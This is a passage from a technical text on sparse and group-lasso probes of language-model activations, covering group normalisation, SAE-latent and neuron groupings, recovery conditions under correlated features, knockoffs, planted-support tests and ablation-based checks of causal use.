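Scaling every column to variance one, as Liu and Zhang do, also removes the invariance. The section on the penalty used a group of two coordinates that have a correlation of 0.9 with each other and correlations of 0.3 and 0 with the label. That group entered at $\lambda = 0.21$. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives two uncorrelated coordinates with variances of 0.1 and 1.9. After scaling to variance one, their correlations with the label are 0.67 and 0.15, and the group enters at 0.49, even though the network and the labels are the same.

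Orthonormalising the whole group, the shortcut from the section on the penalty, solves this. The penalty then depends only on $X_j\beta_j$, which no invertible matrix $S$ can change, so the example enters at 0.49 on any axes. *Predicting Responses from Weighted Networks with Node Covariates* (2022) credits Simon and Tibshirani with recommending orthonormalisation. *Group descent algorithms for nonconvex penalized linear and logistic regression models* (2012) uses a singular value decomposition to extend the method to groups with linearly dependent columns.

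The choice also matters for rarely active inputs, such as many SAE latents. *A Note on Coding and Standardization of Categorical Variables* (2018) shows that without such scaling, the group lasso penalises rare categories too heavily.

However, orthonormalisation treats directions with almost no variance the same as all others. It also fails when a group has at least as many columns as texts, such as a layer with 4,096 coordinates and 2,000 texts, because the group can then fit any labels perfectly. A researcher could keep only the leading principal components. For a head, it is better to compute them from its contribution to the stream, $W_Or$, than from $r$, since $S$ changes $r$ but not $W_Or$.

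### Sources of groups

Researchers can take groups from the architecture, from the list of labels, or from patterns in the activations.

| Groups | Fixed before the labels are known? | Overlap | Effect of a poor partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | Yes | None | A signal along one direction still costs 128 coefficients |
| Layers | Yes | None for layer outputs, but the stream at each depth contains all earlier outputs | One useful neuron brings in thousands of others |
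| One neuron across labels | Yes, given the list of labels | None | The probe can miss a neuron that serves one label |
| SAE latents active together | Only if the method ignores the labels | Possible between groups from different prompts | Chance coactivation adds irrelevant latents |
| Neuron groups from matrix factorisation | Yes, if the method ignores the labels | Common | Dropping one group can remove neurons that another needs |
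| Multi-dimensional features | Yes, if the method ignores the labels | No shared latents, but directions can overlap | A split feature needs several groups |

Selection theorems treat the groups as fixed. If a researcher builds groups from the same labels that train the probe, an irrelevant group can look relevant. Suppose there are 2,000 texts and 4,096 independent, irrelevant columns. If we divide the columns into 32 fixed groups of 128, the highest root mean square correlation between a group and the label is about 0.025. A group made of the 128 columns with the largest correlations would reach about 0.057, so it would easily pass a threshold just high enough to exclude every fixed group. Finding the groups on separate data avoids this problem.

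### SAE latents that are active together

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) built groups from SAE latents in Gemma 2 2B, with 16,384 latents per layer. For each prompt, they kept the five most active latents at every token. They linked two latents in adjacent layers if their activations across the prompt's tokens correlated above 0.9, and removed latents active on more than 1% of tokens in a large corpus. Each connected set of the remaining latents formed a group.

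They then asked the model for the capitals, currencies and languages of ten countries. To change the country in a question, they switched off that country's group and amplified a second country's group. The table shows how often the model gave the answer for the second country.

| What they changed | Whole groups | Single most influential latents |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 96% | 83% |
| Relation, such as capital or currency | 93% | 83% |
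| Both | 90% | 75% |

Groups worked less well for changing verbs, for example into the past tense, with success rates of 48%, 23% and 19%. The researchers also chose the group for each concept partly by hand, using its effects on the output. A correlation above 0.9 within one short prompt is weak evidence on its own, because two unrelated latents that are active only at the same token have a correlation of 1.

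Coactivation groups could still help a probe. A lasso might pick any one of several nearly identical latents, whereas a group penalty selects or drops them together. The irrepresentable condition then has to limit only correlations between groups, not within them.

### Neuron groups that overlap

In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) factorised a matrix of MLP activations as $A \approx ZY$, where $A$ has one row per neuron and one column per token. Each column of $Z$ is a combination of neurons, and $Y$ records how strongly each combination is present at each token. They required $Y$ to be non-negative and kept only the largest entries in each column of $Z$. They used 100 to 400 combinations per layer in Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small. To test a combination, they had a language model describe it and write sentences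 with and without the described concept. More than 75% of the combinations matched the sentences with the concept better than those without it.

The combinations for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each day also had neurons of its own. Amplifying the core neurons in GPT-2 Large raised the logits of all seven day names by 4.7 to 6.0. Amplifying one day's own neurons raised that day's logit by 0.5 to 4.5 and lowered almost all the others.

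An ordinary group lasso handles overlapping groups badly because setting a group to zero removes all its members, including those it shares with other groups (Jacob, Obozinski and Vert, 2009, *Group Lasso with Overlap and Graph Lasso*). To find the neurons for "Monday", a probe would drop the groups for the other six days, and so lose the core neurons that all seven days share. Jacob, Obozinski and Vert instead give each group its own copy of the shared columns and apply the group lasso to the enlarged design matrix. The support is then typically a union of groups.

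They tested this on simulated data with 82 variables in ten groups of ten. Neighbouring groups shared two variables, and two of the groups were relevant. With 50 examples and the best penalty strength, the method found the exact support in 92% of datasets. The lasso never found it with fewer than 100 examples.

Jacob and colleagues also prove selection consistency under a condition similar to Bach's, but only if there is a unique lowest-penalty way to divide the true coefficients among the groups. A label such as "mentions any weekday" might depend only on the core neurons, which all seven groups share. Any of the groups could then supply the core, so the division would not be unique and the choice of day would be arbitrary.

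### Features with several dimensions

Some features need more than one direction, such as the days of the week, which a network may arrange in a circle. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) explain in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* why a standard SAE splits such a feature into many latents. Two latents at right angles can represent every point on a circle of radius $t$, but a point halfway between them needs activations of $0.71t$ on both. The SAE's ℓ1 penalty grows with the sum of the activations, which is $1.41t$ here. A latent that points straight at the same point would need an activation of only $t$, so adding one lowers the penalty.

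Covering the circle takes about 16 directions if only one latent is active at a time and the error is at most a tenth of the radius. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that for a feature of dimension $d$ and an error of $\varepsilon$, the number of directions grows at least in proportion to $(t/\varepsilon)^{d-1}$.

They instead divide the latents into blocks, keep the blocks with the longest activation vectors, and penalise the number of dimensions each block uses. In the idealised case of a single feature spread evenly over a sphere, they prove that the best solution uses one block and is unique up to the choice of block and a rotation within it. A probe on such blocks should therefore use $q = 2$, which is invariant to that rotation.

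In GPT-2, earlier researchers had found 9 standard SAE latents for days, 16 for months and 10 for years. Dalili and Mahdavi found one block of six directions that responded to all three. The block probably does not capture these concepts completely, because accounting for 90% of the variance in the model's activations for them took 14 dimensions.

The new method also reduced absorption, in which a specific latent replaces a general one. Li and Ren, in *Unlocking Hierarchical Concept Discovery in Language Models Through Geometric Regularization*, give the example of a latent for "short" replacing one for "starts with S". On GPT-2, with equal training data, Dalili and Mahdavi measured mean absorption of 0.046, versus 0.114 for the best standard SAE. Their SAE explained slightly less of the activations' variance, 98.9% versus 99.3%.

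Splitting affects some labels more than others. A probe for "is a day of the week" might need all nine day latents, although one block would be enough. A probe for "Monday" might need only one latent, and a block would add irrelevant dimensions.

### When the groups cut across the signal

A poor choice of partition can also make a signal harder to detect. Suppose that a researcher has 5,000 texts and 4,096 orthonormal columns, of which eight have a correlation of 0.1 with the label and the rest have none. If the eight columns form one group, its root mean square correlation is about 0.1. The highest value that arises by chance among the other 511 groups of eight is about 0.025, so the relevant group is easy to identify. If each relevant column instead falls into a different group, the signal in each group is only $0.1/\sqrt8 = 0.035$, which is much closer to the highest chance value. Selecting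 all eight groups also includes 56 irrelevant columns.

Even when the groups are correct, the group lasso may select large irrelevant ones. Across eight simulations in *Group Lasso for generalized linear models in high dimension* (2013), it almost always included the relevant groups, but its average false positive rate ranged from 29% to 74%.

### Superposition and approximate sparsity

Superposition requires few features to be active on each input, while a sparse probe requires few coordinates to predict one feature. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) measured sparsity of the first kind by decomposing activations into combinations of learned directions and estimating how many were active at once. In four small BERT models, every layer was sparse by this measure, and the first and last layers were the sparsest. Even in such layers, a probe could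 need a nonzero coefficient on every coordinate to predict a label.

Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, analyses features with random directions $a_i$. If $x_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, the activation vector is $\sum_i x_ia_i$, and its inner product with $a_i$ gives an estimate of $x_i$. When $k$ of $m$ features are active and there is no other noise, all the estimates are within $\varepsilon$ of the truth with probability at least $1 - \delta$ if the number of dimensions is at least

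$$\frac{2k}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2m}{\delta}.$$

For 10 active features out of 16,384, an error of 0.5 and a 1% failure probability, this is about 1,200 dimensions. To guarantee the result for every possible set of active features at once, the number of dimensions must instead grow roughly with $k^2$, where $k$ is the number of active features.

In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the coefficients of the readout vector $a_i$ have a typical size of 0.016. The largest 508 account for only half of its squared length, and it takes about 1,820 to reach 90%, so there is no small support to find. But a probe could read the feature from almost any set of about 1,200 coordinates. Three disjoint sets of that size could all predict the label well, so good accuracy from part of the stream does not show that the feature is located there.

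Groups do not help if the signal is spread evenly over them too. For example, a label's variance might be 20% signal and 80% noise, with the signal split equally among 32 heads of 128 orthonormal coordinates each. Including a head then explains 0.6% of the label's variance, but estimating its coefficients by least squares on $n$ texts adds an error of $128 \times 0.8/n$. This error is 1.0% with 10,000 texts, so the best probe uses no heads, but it falls to 0.3% with 30,000 texts, and the best probe then uses all 32.

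If each head instead contributes half as much as the one before (10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on), the best probe uses four heads with 10,000 texts, five with 30,000 and seven with 100,000. This is approximate sparsity, the case that oracle inequalities cover. The population support still contains all 32 heads, so a probe that returns only the four strongest makes 28 mistakes by the standard of selection consistency, even though it predicts better than one that uses all 32.

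## Correlated activations and tests of recovery

Even when only a few groups determine a label, correlated activations can make a probe select the wrong ones. Recent papers disagree on whether language models meet the conditions of sparse-recovery theory. Part of the disagreement comes from confusing the overlap between directions in an SAE's dictionary with the correlation between columns of activations across examples.

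### Overlapping directions and correlated columns

An SAE approximates an activation vector as $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are directions of length one and $z$ holds the activations of the latents. Recovering $z$ from a single $h$ is a sparse regression, with $h$ as the response and $D$ as the design matrix. The irrepresentable condition for this regression depends on $D^\top D$, which contains the cosines between directions. The largest absolute cosine between two different directions is the coherence, $\mu$, of the dictionary $D$.

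Fitting a probe on latents is a different regression, with one row per text and one column per latent. Its irrepresentable condition depends on how the latents' activations correlate across texts, and $D$ does not appear in it.

| | Dictionary coherence | Design correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Compares | Two directions in activation space | Two columns of activations across examples |
| Changes with the probe's dataset | No | Yes |
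| Affects | Which latents we recover from one activation vector | Which columns a probe selects |

The cosine between two latents' directions can be high while the correlation between their activations is low, and vice versa. Latents for "Monday" and "Tuesday" might have directions with a cosine of 0.9 but never be active on the same token. If each is active on 1% of tokens, always at the same strength, their correlation is only −0.01. Two latents with directions at right angles could instead be active on exactly the same texts at the same strength, which would give a correlation of 1.

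If a probe uses neurons or stream coordinates as inputs, both quantities matter, because the covariance matrix of $h$ is then approximately $D\,\mathrm{Cov}(z)\,D^\top$.

### Many weak correlations can add up

Suppose that each pair of relevant activations has a correlation of 0.1, that an irrelevant activation has a correlation of 0.2 with each of them, and that all the true coefficients are positive. With $s$ relevant activations, the value in the irrepresentable condition is

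$$\frac{0.2\,s}{1 + 0.1\,(s-1)} .$$

The value is 0.71 for five relevant activations and 1.05 for ten. It has to be below one, so the same correlations pass with five relevant activations but fail with ten.

| Relevant variables | Value for single activations | Value for heads with perpendicular coefficients | Variance of the irrelevant variable that the relevant ones explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 7% |
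| 5 | 0.71 | 0.32 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.05 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 20 | 1.38 | 0.31 | 28% |
| 50 | 1.69 | 0.24 | 34% |

The third column is for heads instead of single activations. Each head has 128 orthonormal coordinates, and matching coordinates of different heads have the same correlations as the single activations did. The group lasso passes for any number of heads if their coefficient vectors are at right angles to each other. If the vectors all point the same way, the values are the same as for single activations.

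Checking only for pairs with a correlation above 0.7 would not reveal this problem. The signs of the coefficients also matter, as in the three-activation example from the section on exact selection. Of the 1,024 possible sign patterns for ten coefficients, only the all-positive and all-negative patterns fail. But a signal such as "is in French" may well appear in many places with the same sign.

### Measurements of dictionaries

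Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (2026) state in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* that the dictionaries of language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition, because they have more directions than dimensions. They measured coherence, not the condition itself. In TopK SAEs, which keep only the $k$ most active latents for each input, the largest cosine between two directions was 0.99 for Pythia-70M and 1.00 for Llama 3.1 8B. If two directions are identical, the condition fails whenever exactly one of them belongs to the true set.

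However, having more directions than dimensions isn't enough to violate the condition. The SAE for Llama had 131,072 directions in 4,096 dimensions. If these were random and 128 were active, the value in the condition would typically reach only about 0.8 for the worst inactive latent. The measured coherence is therefore better evidence of a violation than the dictionary's size.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them*, report the opposite result for an SAE with 2,048 latents, trained on a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters. They assume that activations are sparse combinations of true directions with low coherence, and report that the SAE's directions meet this assumption. With no noise, their proof needs $(2k-1)\mu < 1$, so with ten active latents ($k = 10$) the coherence $\mu$ must be below 0.053. The proof also treats the minimum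 strength of an active feature as if it were the maximum, so it covers only features of equal strength. They check the SAE's directions because the true ones are unknown, but the SAE's could be well separated even if the true ones overlap.

Such conditions are sufficient for recovery but rarely necessary. In *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, Mendoza-Smith (2026) proves recovery under two such conditions for a new type of SAE, but warns that they do not guarantee it in every experimental setting.

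Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, examined only directions that an SAE is likely to use together. For each input to Pythia-160M, they took the 80 strongest latents, computed the matrix of cosines between their directions, and measured how far its eigenvalues were from one. The average squared deviation was 0.183 for a TopK SAE. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give about 0.10, so the overlap was moderate.

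Nelson and colleagues also prove that a stable dictionary does not guarantee stable latents, because two encoders can use the same directions and reconstruct equally well while activating different latents. When they trained TopK SAEs twice on the same data, matched directions had an average cosine of 0.81, but for a given input, the latents active in both SAEs made up only 40% of those active in either. Other SAE designs had overlaps between 38% and 63%, yet sparse probes had nearly the same accuracy on all the designs (0.906 to 0.909), so probe accuracy did not indicate how stable the latents were.

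### Measurements across examples

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a single direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the variance across tokens in the middle-layer activations of ten models. The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at certain tokens.

The correlations between coordinates depend on how the dominant direction is spread over them, as well as on this share of the variance. In GPT-2, the dominant direction accounts for 97% of the variance. If that direction and the remaining variance were both spread evenly over all 768 coordinates, any two coordinates would have a correlation of about 0.97 or −0.97. If the direction lay along a single coordinate, it would cause no correlation. Massive activations are closer to the single-coordinate case, but even for a coordinate with a weight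 of only 0.006 on the dominant direction, about half the variance would come from that direction.

The effect also depends on the choice of tokens. Leaving out the first token of each text reduced the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but the share remained at 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. A probe that uses only last tokens might therefore avoid the problem in some models but not others.

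SAEs trained with different random seeds reconstruct this dominant direction from different sets of latents. Delisle and Tan ranked GPT-2's latents by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one from the SAE's reconstruction. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another training run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. If a probe selects a latent with no counterpart, the result is specific to one SAE. Removing the dominant direction before training and adding it back afterwards raised the share of top latents with a counterpart to between 73% and 99.5% in the affected models.

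In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring what matters for a probe. They repeated the lasso procedure of *H-Neurons* on Gemma 3 4B, with each of 348,160 neurons as a separate input, and checked whether the selected neurons had close substitutes.

| Questions | Selected neurons | With a correlation above 0.7 to an unselected neuron | Average overlap between resamples | Also among the top neurons of a ridge probe |
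|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The overlap is the number of neurons in both selections divided by the number in either. With 500 examples and independent Gaussian columns, the highest correlation expected by chance would be only about 0.2, so the correlations with these substitutes are probably real. A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open, with an AUC of 0.72, although the selections for the two datasets shared only one neuron. Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict false answers but do not uniquely locate the signal.

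Other lasso selections have been more stable. *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models* (2026) used more than 32,000 SAE features to predict brain activity. How often the lasso selected each feature correlated at 0.85 and 0.87 between different sets of stimuli. The selections for individual brain locations were also reproducible, which matters because totals over many locations can hide substitutions at single ones.

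*A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* reports average overlaps of 0.67 to 0.76 between pairs of fits. Those fits came from five-fold cross-validation, so any two shared 75% to 80% of their training texts. Cavus and colleagues used bootstrap resamples, two of which share only about 63% of their distinct examples, so the two sets of overlaps are not directly comparable.

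None of these studies checks the irrepresentable condition for a probe, which would require knowing the true support. Using the selected set instead can make the condition appear to hold when it does not. In the three-activation example, a strong penalty selects only the irrelevant $x_3$. If we treat $x_3$ as the true support, the value for $x_1$ and $x_2$ is 0.6, which would satisfy the condition.

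### Near-copies across layers

Probes that combine the residual stream from several depths have strongly correlated columns, because a coordinate after layer 7 equals the same coordinate after layer 6 plus an update. If each update is uncorrelated with the stream and increases the coordinate's variance by 10%, the coordinate's values have a correlation of 0.95 between neighbouring layers and 0.79 between layers five apart.

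If the label depends only on the coordinate after layer 6, the value in the irrepresentable condition is 0.95 for the copies after layers 5 and 7, so the condition holds by a margin of only 0.047. In the bound of Obozinski and colleagues, the number of examples that guarantees success grows with one over the margin squared, which is about 460 here. On a realistic dataset, small chance variations in the sample may determine which layer the probe selects.

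A researcher can instead use the layers' outputs as the probe's inputs, since the outputs are uncorrelated in this example. This removes the correlation but makes the support less sparse. The coordinate after layer 6 is the sum of the token's starting value and six outputs, so a label that had one relevant column now has seven.

The BERT study combined 768 coordinates from each of 12 layers. Replacing the selected coordinates with their averages left a separate ridge probe's accuracy largely intact, as we would expect if other coordinates carried the same signal. For text from models trained to follow instructions, 30% to 36% of the selected coordinates were in the last layer. The other layers contain near-copies of these coordinates, so the signal may not be confined to the last layer.

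### What the remedies return

Statisticians have several ways of dealing with correlated columns, and they help with different problems. The table compares them on the example with ten relevant activations and on two nearly identical columns that carry the same signal.

| Remedy | Irrelevant activation with a correlation of 0.2 to ten relevant ones | Two nearly identical columns |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive weights | Excluded if the first fit is accurate | One or both, depending on the first fit |
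| Ridge term | Still selected | Both, with similar coefficients |
| Merging correlated columns | Still selected | The pair, as one group |
| Stability selection | Still selected | Possibly neither |
| Group knockoffs | Excluded, up to a chosen error rate | The pair, if they form one group |

**Adaptive weights** penalise a group more if a first fit gave it small coefficients, as in the two-step methods from the section on exact selection. Bach points out that the group lasso is always consistent if the weights are high enough on the irrelevant groups and low enough on the relevant ones. In the example with ten relevant activations, a 6% higher weight on the irrelevant one is enough. Near-copies are harder, because a correlation of 0.95 makes the standard errors of an ordinary least-squares first fit about 3.3 times larger, and those errors carry over into the weights.

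**A ridge term** $\frac{\eta}{2}\|\beta\|_2^2$ makes the solution unique and gives similar columns similar coefficients, but it also shrinks the relevant coefficients further and so leaves more of their signal in the residual. If all the true coefficients equal one, the value in the example becomes

$$\frac{0.2\,s\,(1 + \eta/\lambda)}{1 + 0.1\,(s-1) + \eta} .$$

For $\lambda = \eta = 0.1$, it rises from 0.71 to 1.33 with five relevant activations, and from 1.05 to 2.0 with ten. The ridge term can therefore cause a wrong selection where the lasso alone would be correct.

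Chaudhry and colleagues combine both remedies when training SAEs, basing each latent's weight on a running average of its activation. On Llama 3.1 8B, with about 128 active latents per input, this reduced the share of latents that were never active from 80% to 39%, but the explained variance fell from 0.66 to 0.47. They prove that their method finds the true latents without an irrepresentable condition. However, the proof assumes that the running averages converge to the true average activations, which are zero for every latent outside the true set. This amounts to assuming that the weights already identify the right latents.

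**Merging** means grouping columns whose correlation exceeds some cutoff before fitting the probe. The researcher then claims only that the label depends on something in the group, without distinguishing its members. The groups can become large. In the example with near-copies, a cutoff of 0.7 links each layer to its neighbours and so puts all 12 in one group, even though the first and last have a correlation of only 0.59. Merging doesn't help with many weak correlations, because none of them reaches the cutoff.

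Neuroscientists face a similar problem, since many brain locations may carry the same information. *Representational similarity learning reveals a graded multidimensional semantic space* describes grOWL, a penalty designed for signals that are sparse and redundant. grOWL keeps or drops each measurement for all outputs together, like the multi-task penalty from the section on the ℓ1-ℓq penalty.

**Stability selection** fits the probe to many random subsamples and keeps the columns selected in a large share of them. The BERT study used a similar rule, keeping coordinates selected in at least 12 of 15 fits, which left between 45 and 62 for each text generator. A theorem by Meinshausen and Bühlmann bounds the expected number of false selections by

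$$\frac{a^2}{(2\pi - 1)\,m} ,$$

where $a$ is the average number of columns selected per fit, $\pi$ is the required share and $m$ is the number of columns. With 74 selections per fit, a share of 0.8 and 9,216 columns, the bound is about one. But the theorem requires subsamples of half the data and assumes that all irrelevant columns are equally likely to be selected. A near-copy of a relevant column is much more likely to be selected than an unrelated one.

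A probe can make the same wrong selection on nearly every subsample, as it does with large subsamples in the example with ten relevant activations. A stability threshold can also exclude both of two near-copies that carry real signal. If each is selected in half the subsamples, neither meets a threshold of 80%. Counting how often the probe selects at least one of the pair would avoid this.

### Controlling the error rate with knockoffs

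Knockoffs are artificial columns that limit the expected share of false selections. Each column $X_j$ gets a knockoff $\tilde X_j$, which the researcher generates without looking at the labels. Swapping any set of columns with their knockoffs must leave the joint distribution of all columns unchanged. A lasso probe fitted to both sets then gives every column a score

$$W_j = |\hat\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j| ,$$

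where $\tilde\beta_j$ is the knockoff's coefficient. For an irrelevant column, a nonzero score is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of scores below $-t$ therefore estimates how many irrelevant columns have scores above $t$. For a target rate $\alpha$, the method selects the columns with $W_j \ge t$, using the smallest $t$ for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le \alpha .$$

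This works without an irrepresentable condition and even if the label is not linear in the activations, but the researcher has to know the joint distribution of the activations. A column is "irrelevant" here if it provides no information about the label beyond what the other columns provide.

*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) applied the method to SAE latents in Pythia-70M, using 4,096 sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. The method selected 129 of the 512 most active latents at a target rate of 0.1. That rate is an average over repeated experiments, so it doesn't guarantee that at most 13 of the 129 are false. The knockoffs came from a Gaussian distribution with the latents' estimated covariances, but latents that are exactly zero on many inputs are not Gaussian, so the true error rate could differ from the target. Measuring the true rate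 would require labels for which the relevant latents are known.

Knockoffs are less useful when columns are nearly identical. If two columns have a correlation of 0.95, Enkhbayar's construction gives each one a knockoff that has a correlation of at least 0.9 with it, so even a relevant column is hard to distinguish from its knockoff. If the two columns are identical, both are irrelevant by the definition above, because each already provides the other's information.

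Group knockoffs reduce this problem by swapping only whole groups. They compare the coefficients of each group with those of its knockoff, using $W_j = \|\hat\beta_j\|_2 - \|\tilde\beta_j\|_2$. If the two near-copies form one group and are independent of all the other activations, their knockoffs can be independent of the near-copies. The method selects groups and limits the expected share of false ones.

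The method cannot return a short list at a low error rate. The numerator in the rule is at least one, so a target error rate of 0.1 requires at least ten selected groups. In a layer with 32 heads, three of them relevant, the method would usually select no heads at that target. Selecting exactly three would require a target of at least one third.

### A test with planted groups

A researcher can test how often a probe selects the right groups by generating labels from known groups of real activations. No one seems to have published such a test for group-sparse probes of language models. In the closest work, Cox and Rogers (2021) used simulated neural networks with known informative units to compare methods for analysing brain images.

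Using real activations matters because success on artificial ones may not carry over. Nelson and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial activations built from a known dictionary. Their best design activated almost the same latents in every training run, with an overlap of 0.997. On Pythia-160M, the same design had an overlap of 0.375, slightly lower than the standard TopK SAE's.

A planted-support test could work as follows:

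1. Record the activations $X$ for the texts that the real probe will use, and form the same groups.
2. Choose $s$ groups at random and draw a coefficient vector for each.
3. Compute $X\beta^*$ and add independent Gaussian noise, so that the planted groups explain, for example, half the variance of the label.
4. Fit the probe for a range of $\lambda$.
5. Count the false groups, which the probe selects although they are irrelevant, and the missed groups, which are relevant but not selected.
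6. Repeat with new groups and noise, and vary $n$, $s$ and $q$.

With four values of $n$, four of $s$, three of $q$ and 100 repetitions, this takes 4,800 fits over the range of $\lambda$. The researcher should record errors both at the best $\lambda$ for each planted set and at the $\lambda$ that cross-validation chooses. If errors are high only at the cross-validated $\lambda$, the problem is the choice of $\lambda$. If they are high at every $\lambda$, the cause may be correlation or too few texts.

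To separate these causes, the researcher can shuffle the texts independently for each group and generate new labels from the shuffled activations. Shuffling removes nearly all correlation between groups and leaves the correlations within each group unchanged. If the errors disappear, correlation between groups caused them.

When the support is known, the researcher can also compute the leakage $L_j$ (from the section on exact selection) for every irrelevant group without fitting anything. Repeating this for thousands of planted supports would show how often real activations meet the irrepresentable condition.

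The choice of coefficients strongly affects the result. Random signs, or random coefficient vectors for heads, would almost always avoid the failure in the example with ten relevant activations. A more realistic test would train a separate probe on each head with the real labels and use the probes' coefficients, scaled to equal strength. If many heads carry the same signal, these planted contributions will be correlated like the real ones.

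Some false groups are also more misleading than others. If a probe selects head 5 when the network uses head 4, and the two heads have nearly identical outputs, the probe has at least found the right signal. The researcher could count such substitutions separately from selections of unrelated heads.

Further versions can each break one assumption. Setting the label to 1 above its median and 0 otherwise tests the effect of nonlinearity. Adding noise shared by all tokens of a document tests the effect of dependent rows. Giving each planted group half the strength of the previous one tests the effect of approximate sparsity. Removing a planted group from the probe's inputs shows what the probe selects in its place.

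Passing the test is necessary for trusting a selection, but not sufficient. A probe that often fails on planted labels, which are linear and sparse by design, may still be right about a particular real label, but there is little reason to trust its selection. Passing shows only that the probe works for labels like the planted ones, and a real label may depend on many groups or on activations that the researcher did not record.

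## Whether the selected groups are the ones the network uses

A probe could pass the planted-support test every time and still select groups that the network does not use to compute its output.

### Two ways to name the wrong groups

Suppose that a label $Y$ has variance one, and that two heads each output the label plus independent noise:

$$h_1 = Y + e_1, \quad \mathrm{Var}(e_1) = 0.25, \qquad h_2 = Y + e_2, \quad \mathrm{Var}(e_2) = 0.01 .$$

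Later layers read only $h_1$. We scale both columns to variance one. The correlation with the label is 0.894 for $h_1$ and 0.995 for $h_2$, and the two columns have a correlation of 0.890 with each other. As $\lambda$ falls, $h_2$ enters a lasso probe first, at 0.995. While $h_2$ is alone in the fit, the covariance of $h_1$ with the residual is about $0.009 + 0.890\lambda$, which stays below $\lambda$ until $\lambda$ falls to 0.08. The probe therefore selects only $h_2$, the head that later layers do not read, for any $\lambda$ between 0.08 and 0.995.

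Below 0.08 the probe selects both heads, which is the correct population support, but the best coefficient for $h_2$ is still about 22 times larger than the one for $h_1$. If the noise in $h_1$ were the noise in $h_2$ plus additional noise, the population support would be $h_2$ alone, as with heads 17 and 4 in the French example.

Changing the regression target fixes the problem in this example. If the network's output equals $h_1$ and we regress that output, rather than the label, on both heads, the lasso selects only $h_1$ for every $\lambda$ below 1.12. This works without error here for the same reason that the logit decomposition is exact.

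A probe can also miss a group that the network uses. Suppose the outputs of two heads, $h_3$ and $h_4$, are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability. The label is their product, and the network multiplies them to get its answer. No linear combination of the two correlates with the label, so the population support is empty. Yet replacing either head's output with zero makes the network's answer zero, whatever the label is.

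Both mismatches occur in trained networks. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studies vision transformers that count objects. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the object tokens, but replacing those tokens' activations no longer affected the prediction. In middle layers, replacing them flipped predictions even though probes recovered little about the count. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026), linear maps could recover a concept's category in all four models tested. But in Qwen3 14B, editing activations along the same directions only weakly affected the predicted words.

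### Necessity, sufficiency and the replacement value

Ablation can test whether a set of groups is necessary or sufficient for a behaviour. The set is necessary if ablating it damages the behaviour, and sufficient if the behaviour survives when we ablate everything else. In the French example, head 9 is necessary for predicting French, because every language needs it, but it is not sufficient. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, each is sufficient but not necessary.

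The result can depend on the replacement value. If a head always outputs the same number and later layers rely on it, replacing that number with zero hurts the network's performance, while replacing it with the head's average output changes nothing.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all such replacements on one scale. They pair each true statement with a false one that differs only in the claim it makes. If a neuron has activation $a$ on one statement and $a'$ on its partner, replacing $a$ with $v$ has the dose

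$$\frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2} .$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the partner statement. Suppose a neuron has activation 6 on true statements and 4 on false ones. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −5 on a true statement and +5 on a false one, so zero ablation gives the network an exaggerated "false" signal in both cases instead of removing the signal. Setting the neuron to its average of 5 gives a dose of 0 in both cases.

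The researchers applied this to true-or-false judgments in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, replacing the values of one or two MLP neurons with those from the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and wrong answers, so a very small set of neurons has a large causal effect on this behaviour.

### Why removing one group at a time can fail

Suppose two heads each output the same positive signal, and a later layer takes the larger of the two. Removing either head alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the signal. If we ablate one head at a time, neither seems to belong to a group the network uses.

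In a well-known case, three attention heads help GPT-2 Small, an early language model with 124 million parameters, write the name "Mary" after a text like "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that removing all three heads changes the margin between the two names, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the three heads together with the backups does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

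Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring each head's ablation effect once with the three main heads present and once with them removed, then ranking heads by how much the effect grows. This method ranked a known backup above another head with probability 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that examined only the intact network. They also prove that a backup can have exactly the same activations and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant component. A probe of the intact network's activations therefore could not tell the two apart.

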